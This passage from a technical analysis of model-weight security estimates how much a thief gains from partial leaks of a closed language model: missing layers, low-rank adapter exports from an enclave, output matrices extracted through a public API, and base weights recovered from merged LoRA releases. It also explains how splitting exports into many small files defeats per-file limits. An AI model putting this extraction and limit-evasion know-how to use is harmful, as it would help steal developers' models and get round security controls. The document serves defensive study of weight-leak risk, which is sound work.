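One of the comparison designs left only the first six layers exposed, which is 19% of the layers in the three smaller models and 7.5% in Llama-2-70B. The attacker's copies averaged 22% to 24%, no better than with every layer hidden. The design also added noise to the model's answers, which may have made training harder. Even without the noise, 51,000 examples could hardly have trained the 26 or more missing layers, so the result is weak evidence of how much six layers would help an attacker with more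 training data.

Much smaller omissions did little harm, even in the first layer. When Huang and colleagues hid only the key matrix of Llama-2-7B's first layer, the copy kept about 85% of the original's score on average, compared with 22% when the whole layer was missing. A leak that lacks a few matrices can therefore be far more useful to an attacker than one that lacks a complete early layer.

These attackers knew the exact architecture of the layers withheld from them. A thief who had only some of the layers could infer the shape of each missing layer from its neighbours, but might have to guess how many are missing. The thief could still train on answers from the developer's public service, as this attack does.

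### One exact matrix

An attacker can sometimes obtain part of a model without a leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final projection matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, using only the company's public interface.

An attacker can find a model's width, h, from the scores it gives to the possible next tokens. The scores are Wg, where W is the output matrix, with one row per token and h columns, and g is the last layer's vector of h numbers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 scores per list, but every list is a linear combination of the same h columns. However many prompts the attacker tries, the lists can vary in at most h independent directions, and in practice they nearly always vary in all of them. Counting those directions gives h, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

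The attacker can estimate the size of each layer from the width, because a standard layer has 12h² weights, or about 50 million when h is 2,048. The width doesn't reveal the number of layers, and the attacker learns nothing about the weights inside them. Those weights compute g, so without them the output matrix has no input. In LLaMA-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the output matrix holds 131 million weights, only about 2% of the model. Even when Xu and colleagues kept a model's embedding table, output matrix and two of its layers, the copy did no better after retraining than a model trained from scratch.

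Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrix W only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h by h matrix G. The scores don't determine G, because Wg equals (WG)(G⁻¹g) for any such G. When the researchers tested their method on open models and allowed for this ambiguity, the typical error was at least 30 times smaller than the difference between the true matrix and a random one, and usually much smaller.

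The matrix could be more useful to someone who already had the layers. In a model with the shape of Llama-3.1-8B, someone with both the layers and WG would need to find only the 17 million numbers in G, rather than the 525 million weights in the output matrix. Carlini and colleagues did not test this combination. They measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its full output matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so it may no longer be practical.

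### Fully released fine-tuned versions

Another attack recovers a complete base model almost exactly, but it doesn't start from a partial leak. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, considered a developer who fine-tunes one secret base model several times with LoRA, merges each adapter into the weights and releases all the resulting models in full. For each weight matrix, release number i then contains

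Wᵢ = W + BᵢAᵢ,

where W is the secret base matrix and BᵢAᵢ is a low-rank change. The base is the part that all the releases share. Horwitz and colleagues recovered it without training data and without running the models. For Mistral-7B this took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

In this case, each release is a complete working model that differs from the base by only a low-rank change, so the attacker starts with nearly all of the base model's capability. The attack gives them the model as it was before the developer's fine-tuning, which may have included safety training. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major developer that had released several LoRA-tuned versions of a secret base model.

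Exporting several ordinary adapters from an enclave does not create the same risk, because the outsider would hold only the products BᵢAᵢ, without W.

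## Estimating the value of a leaked adapter and of a leaked set of layers

Llama-3.1-8B is a convenient stand-in for a closed model because its dimensions are public and many of the experiments so far have used it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of the model family, it has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336. Its 32 attention heads share keys and values in groups of four. Each head has 128 dimensions, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), so the key and value matrices are only 4,096 by 1,024.

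| Matrices in each layer | Shape | Weights | Numbers stored per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and attention output | 4,096 by 4,096 | 33.6 million | 16,384 |
| Key and value | 4,096 by 1,024 | 8.4 million | 10,240 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 4,096 by 14,336 | 176.2 million | 55,296 |
| Total | – | 218.1 million | 81,920 |

The 32 layers together have 6.98 billion weights. The embedding table and the output matrix, which are separate in this model, add 1.05 billion. The total of 8.03 billion matches the parameter count in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

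### A low-rank copy of every matrix

Suppose that an adapter leaves an enclave with a rank-r copy of every attention and feed-forward matrix.

| Rank | Numbers stored | File at 16 bits a number | Share of layer weights removed | Bits per original parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42 million | 84 MB | 99.4% | 0.10 |
| 64 | 168 million | 336 MB | 97.6% | 0.38 |
| 256 | 671 million | 1.34 GB | 90.4% | 1.54 |
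| 512 | 1.34 billion | 2.68 GB | 80.8% | 3.08 |

The rank-16 file has exactly as many numbers as the attention matrices of a single layer. It doesn't include the embedding table or the output matrix, which take up another 2.1 GB. The estimates below assume that a thief has both, so they somewhat overstate the value of a leak.

Safari and Hutter's most severe truncation removed 80% of the parameters, which corresponds to rank 532 in every matrix here. Wang and colleagues' smallest copy of LLaMA-7B kept about 11% of the parameters. So rank 512 is at the edge of the tested range, and rank 256 is slightly beyond it. The rank-64 copy keeps about an eighth as many parameters as Safari and Hutter's smallest copies, and the rank-16 copy keeps about a thirty-third as many.

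For the untrained copy, this long extrapolation is fairly safe. Llama-3.1-8B had already lost nearly all its above-chance accuracy when Chekalina and colleagues removed half of its parameters, and all four ranks remove far more. A small amount of retraining probably wouldn't restore much accuracy. With 70% of parameters removed, which corresponds to about rank 800 here, Llama-2-7B had 14% of its above-chance accuracy after SVD-LLM's recovery stage, although that run used only a few million tokens.

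Dividing the same file size better among the matrices could also help. Bini and colleagues made a copy of Llama-2-7B with 70% removed, in which the query, key and value matrices kept only about a seventh of full rank and the feed-forward matrices kept much more. A uniform rank of 512 does the reverse in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping half of the singular values in the key and value matrices and an eighth of those in all the others.

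Even with a large budget, a holder who keeps the copy in low-rank form can only turn a rank-16 leak into a model with 42 million layer weights, about half as many as BERT has. Nobody needs to steal a model that small. The leak could matter more if the holder used it as a starting point for full-size matrices and filled in the missing part by training.

No experiment has tried this, so the best available guide is the set of copies Xu and colleagues made by removing channels. The smallest kept part of every layer and 19% of the parameters, about the same share as a rank-512 copy. After training on 50 billion tokens, it scored 59.3%, compared with 54.2% for a new model of the same shape. If a rank-512 copy had the same 5.1-point lead, and the lead shrank in proportion to rank, a rank-16 copy would lead by 0.16 points.

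A new 16-layer model gained 5.3 points when its training grew from 50 to 250 billion tokens. At that rate, the 0.16-point lead is equivalent to training on about 2 billion tokens. At the training speeds Xia and colleagues reported, 16 GPUs could process that many tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model in about a day.

This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The leading directions may hold much more than their share of what training has learned, just as they hold much more than their share of the squared norm in GPT-3's query matrix. If the rank-16 copy held ten times its share, the same arithmetic would give a saving of about 30 billion tokens. But the saving could also be zero. Xu and colleagues' two-layer copy had ten times as many layer weights as the rank-16 file and saved nothing. Staats and colleagues found that Pythia's large singular directions already matched its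 data after 1,000 of its 143,000 training updates, or about 2 billion tokens. If training finds the leading directions that early, a thief who has them skips only the beginning of the run.

### Why a limit on each file does not limit the total

Since a weight matrix is the sum of its terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, someone can export it a few terms at a time. Suppose one file has terms 1 to 16 for every matrix, a second has terms 17 to 32, and so on. Then k files add up to

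W₁₆ₖ = (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ) + … + (the 16 terms of file k),

which is the rank-16k approximation of W. Thirty-two files of 84 MB therefore make a rank-512 copy of the whole model. After 64 files the key and value matrices are complete, and after 256 files every layer matrix is. (By then the files add up to 19.5 GB, more than the 14 GB that the layers take up when written out in full, because factoring wastes space at high rank.) Safari and Hutter note that such a sum doesn't require perpendicular directions, so whitened terms add up in the same way.

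A limit on rank has a similar gap. An 84 MB file could hold rank 16 for all 32 layers or rank 512 for one layer, and 32 files of either kind can be combined into the same rank-512 copy of all 32 layers.

Several leaked adapters reveal more of W than one does only if they contain different directions. Ten honest projects that each export a rank-16 PiSSA adapter would release slightly different versions of the same 16 directions, so an outsider who collected all ten would learn little more about W than from one. An operator who counted only bytes would overestimate this leak. A more accurate method is to keep every exported adapter, combine their directions, and measure how much of W lies along the combined set. The measurement has to cover all users of a model, since outsiders could pool files from different users. The operator would still need a cap on total bytes, because this method would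 miss weights encoded in another form.

### Two, eight, sixteen or twenty-four layers

One full layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 436 MB at 16 bits per weight, about as much as five rank-16 copies of the whole model. The evidence on leaked layers is much better than the evidence on low-rank copies, because Xu and colleagues cut a model of the same shape to 16, 8, 4 and 2 layers, though they didn't test 24.

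They also ran a 16-layer copy of Meta's released model without retraining. It scored 35.4% on their eight tests, where guessing would get about 34%, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 600. Their own weaker parent model did better after losing half its layers, with a score of 41.5% and a perplexity of 364. This fits Chekalina and colleagues' suggestion that heavily trained models have less redundancy, but the two parents may not have lost the same layers, which could also explain the difference.

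The 16-layer copy of Meta's model scores 61.9% after retraining on 10 billion tokens, so most of the recovery happens within the first 10 billion. Nobody measured this copy at 1 billion tokens. At Xia and colleagues' training speeds, retraining it on 50 billion tokens would take 16 GPUs just under two weeks.

The large-budget figure for 24 layers has to be interpolated between the 16-layer copy, which scores 64.8% after 50 billion tokens, and the intact model, which scores 74.0%. The midpoint is about 69%, slightly above the 68.6% that Xu and colleagues' full-size parent scores after 200 billion tokens. A new 24-layer model would presumably need at least 200 billion tokens to reach 69%, which puts the saving at 150 billion tokens or more.

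The saving for eight layers is much smaller. After 50 billion tokens of training, the copy scores 56.4%, compared with 55.2% for a new model, and its loss is 0.05 lower. If a new eight-layer model improved as fast as the 16-layer one did between 50 and 250 billion tokens, the copy's lead would equal about 20 billion tokens of training measured by accuracy, or 35 billion measured by loss.

### The estimates in one table

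Percentages show the share of the intact model's above-chance accuracy a copy keeps on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. M marks an entry measured in a model of this shape, I marks an interpolation between measured cases, and E marks an extrapolation. The last column gives the number of training tokens a copy saves after 50 billion tokens of retraining. File sizes exclude the embedding table and output matrix.

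| Leaked part | File | No training | Up to 1 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 84 MB | about 0% (E) | about 0% (E) | 0.2 points above a new model (E) | 2 billion (E) |
| Rank 64 | 336 MB | about 0% (E) | about 0% (E) | 0.6 points above (E) | 10 billion (E) |
| Rank 256 | 1.34 GB | about 0% (E) | about 0% (E) | 2.5 points above (E) | 60 billion (E) |
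| Rank 512 | 2.68 GB | about 0% (E) | under 15% (E) | 5 points above (E) | 190 billion (E) |
| 2 layers | 0.9 GB | about 0% (E) | no better than a new model (E) | 35%, new model 35% (M) | none (M) |
| 8 layers | 3.5 GB | about 0% (E) | 17–22% (M) | 56%, new model 53% (M) | 20–35 billion (E) |
| 16 layers | 7.0 GB | 3% (M) | between 3% and 69% (I) | 77%, new model 66% (M) | 125–175 billion (I) |
| 24 layers | 10.5 GB | 71% (M) | 84–90% (M) | about 88% (I) | 150 billion or more (E) |

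The low-rank rows are far less certain than the others. All their large-budget figures are scaled down linearly from a single run on a different kind of copy. They suggest that a rank-512 copy could be worth more than eight complete layers, despite its smaller file. That is plausible, since copies that kept part of every layer also beat copies with whole layers removed in Xu and colleagues' experiments. But the copies that kept part of every layer had exact weights for their remaining channels, while a low-rank copy only approximates every weight.

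The measured small-budget figure for eight layers comes from Hinostroza and colleagues, who trained their copies on the tests' own training examples, so a general-purpose copy would do worse. The 50-billion-token results for two and eight layers come from the weaker parent, and a copy of Meta's model might save a little more. In every measured case, the researchers had the full model when they chose the layers. Lu and colleagues' copies that were missing a random quarter of their layers scored about as well as guessing, even after adapter training, so an unlucky set of 24 layers could be worth far less than the last row implies.

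### A low-rank copy and a coarse copy of equal size

A rank-512 copy takes 2.68 GB, which is enough space to store every layer weight at three bits instead. At the sizes researchers have tested, the three-bit copy performs much better.

| Bits per parameter | Low-rank copy of that size | Coarse copy of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rank 512: about 0% without training (extrapolated) | Llama-3.1-8B: 75–86% without training |
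| 1.5 | Rank 256: about 0% after a small budget (extrapolated) | Qwen2-7B: 52% on MMLU after 50 million tokens |
| 0.58 | Rank 96: about 0% after a small budget (extrapolated) | Qwen2-1.5B: 74% on MMLU after 1 billion tokens |
| 0.1 | Rank 16: about 0% after a small budget (extrapolated) | No task results |

The three-bit row is the best supported, because neither copy was retrained and Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the two kinds directly in LLaMA-7B. The next two rows are less fair to low-rank copies, because Brown and colleagues let the recipient rebuild full-size matrices and train every weight, and nobody has retrained a low-rank copy this way. Some of the gap could therefore come from the repair method. It is unlikely that all of it does, since the coarse copy of Qwen2-1.5B kept three quarters of its exam performance at a size where a low-rank copy would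 be missing more than 96% of the numbers.

At the size of a rank-16 adapter, the evidence doesn't settle which kind of copy is better. According to the main text of Brown and colleagues' paper, the retrained Pythia models collapse at around 0.1 bits per parameter, but a caption gives 0.5 to 0.6 for the smallest one. If the caption is right, an 84 MB coarse copy of an 8-billion-parameter model would be well past the collapse. Brown and colleagues base their hopes for 0.1 bits on the weight error of Llama-3-70B, and the curve for the 8-billion-parameter version was much less favourable.

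Truncation can also be combined with lower numerical precision. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026), a truncation method, reaches small file sizes by removing half as much as the target requires and halving the bits used for each remaining number. An 84 MB file could hold an adapter of rank 16 at 16 bits per number, rank 32 at eight bits or rank 64 at four. An enclave that limits the rank of exported adapters should therefore also fix their numerical precision and limit their size in bytes.

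### What could differ for frontier models

A fixed rank captures a smaller fraction of a larger model. With the dimensions given in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a rank-16 copy is 0.60% of the size of the layer weights in the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.30% in the 70-billion and 0.16% in the 405-billion. The copies take up 84 MB, 414 MB and 1.25 GB respectively. Larger models seem to tolerate truncation better, which could offset some of this loss, but the experiments show that tolerance only for mild cuts. The same fraction of a larger training run is also worth more money.

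Mixture-of-experts models have smaller and far more numerous matrices, so a copy of a given rank captures a larger share of each one. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* lists a model with 30.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and 128 experts in each layer. Each expert's matrices measure 2,048 by 768, and a rank-16 copy has 2.9% as many parameters as the original, almost five times the share in Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-16 copy of the experts alone would take up 1.7 GB. An adapter limited to the attention matrices would cover only about 3% of this model's weights. None of the truncation experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, so it is unknown whether experts survive truncation better or worse than ordinary feed-forward matrices.

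The table probably overstates how much reasoning ability survives. Nearly all its entries come from multiple-choice tests, and mathematical ability deteriorated much sooner in most of the experiments that measured it. Much of a frontier model's commercial value lies in long tasks, where small errors accumulate. If a damaged copy failed at 1% of the steps that the original gets right, and couldn't recover, it would complete only 37% of the hundred-step tasks that the original completes. Developers also use fine-tuning to add many of the abilities that these tasks require, and Staats and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuned abilities depend on the small singular values that a low-rank copy discards first.

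An outsider who can query the complete model can repair a partial copy better by training it on the model's answers. This helps most when little is missing, as when the attackers in Huang and colleagues' study replaced a last layer this way. The gain looks modest for a heavily truncated copy. Bini and colleagues' copy with 70% removed reached a perplexity of 10.9 when trained to match the intact model's probabilities, compared with 13.0 when trained on plain text. An outsider who gets only text from a public service could gain even less. Someone without the fragment could also use the same answers to train a public model, so access to them can make the fragment less valuable even as it improves the repaired copy.

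A good public model would reduce the estimates most. All the savings in the table are relative to starting from random weights, and Xu and colleagues note that they did not test starting from a smaller trained model. Even after 500 billion tokens of retraining, their 16-layer copy of Meta's model performed worse than the intact model, which anyone can download. If a closed model were only as good as Llama-3.1-8B, half of its layers would be worth nothing to an outsider who wanted the best model available.

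The exception is a closed model that its developer fine-tuned from a public one. The public model closely approximates everything missing from the leak, so even a low-rank export could be very valuable if it contained the difference between the two models. An ordinary LoRA adapter contains exactly that difference. Although an adapter reveals almost nothing about a secret base, anyone who obtained one trained on a public base could reconstruct the whole model.
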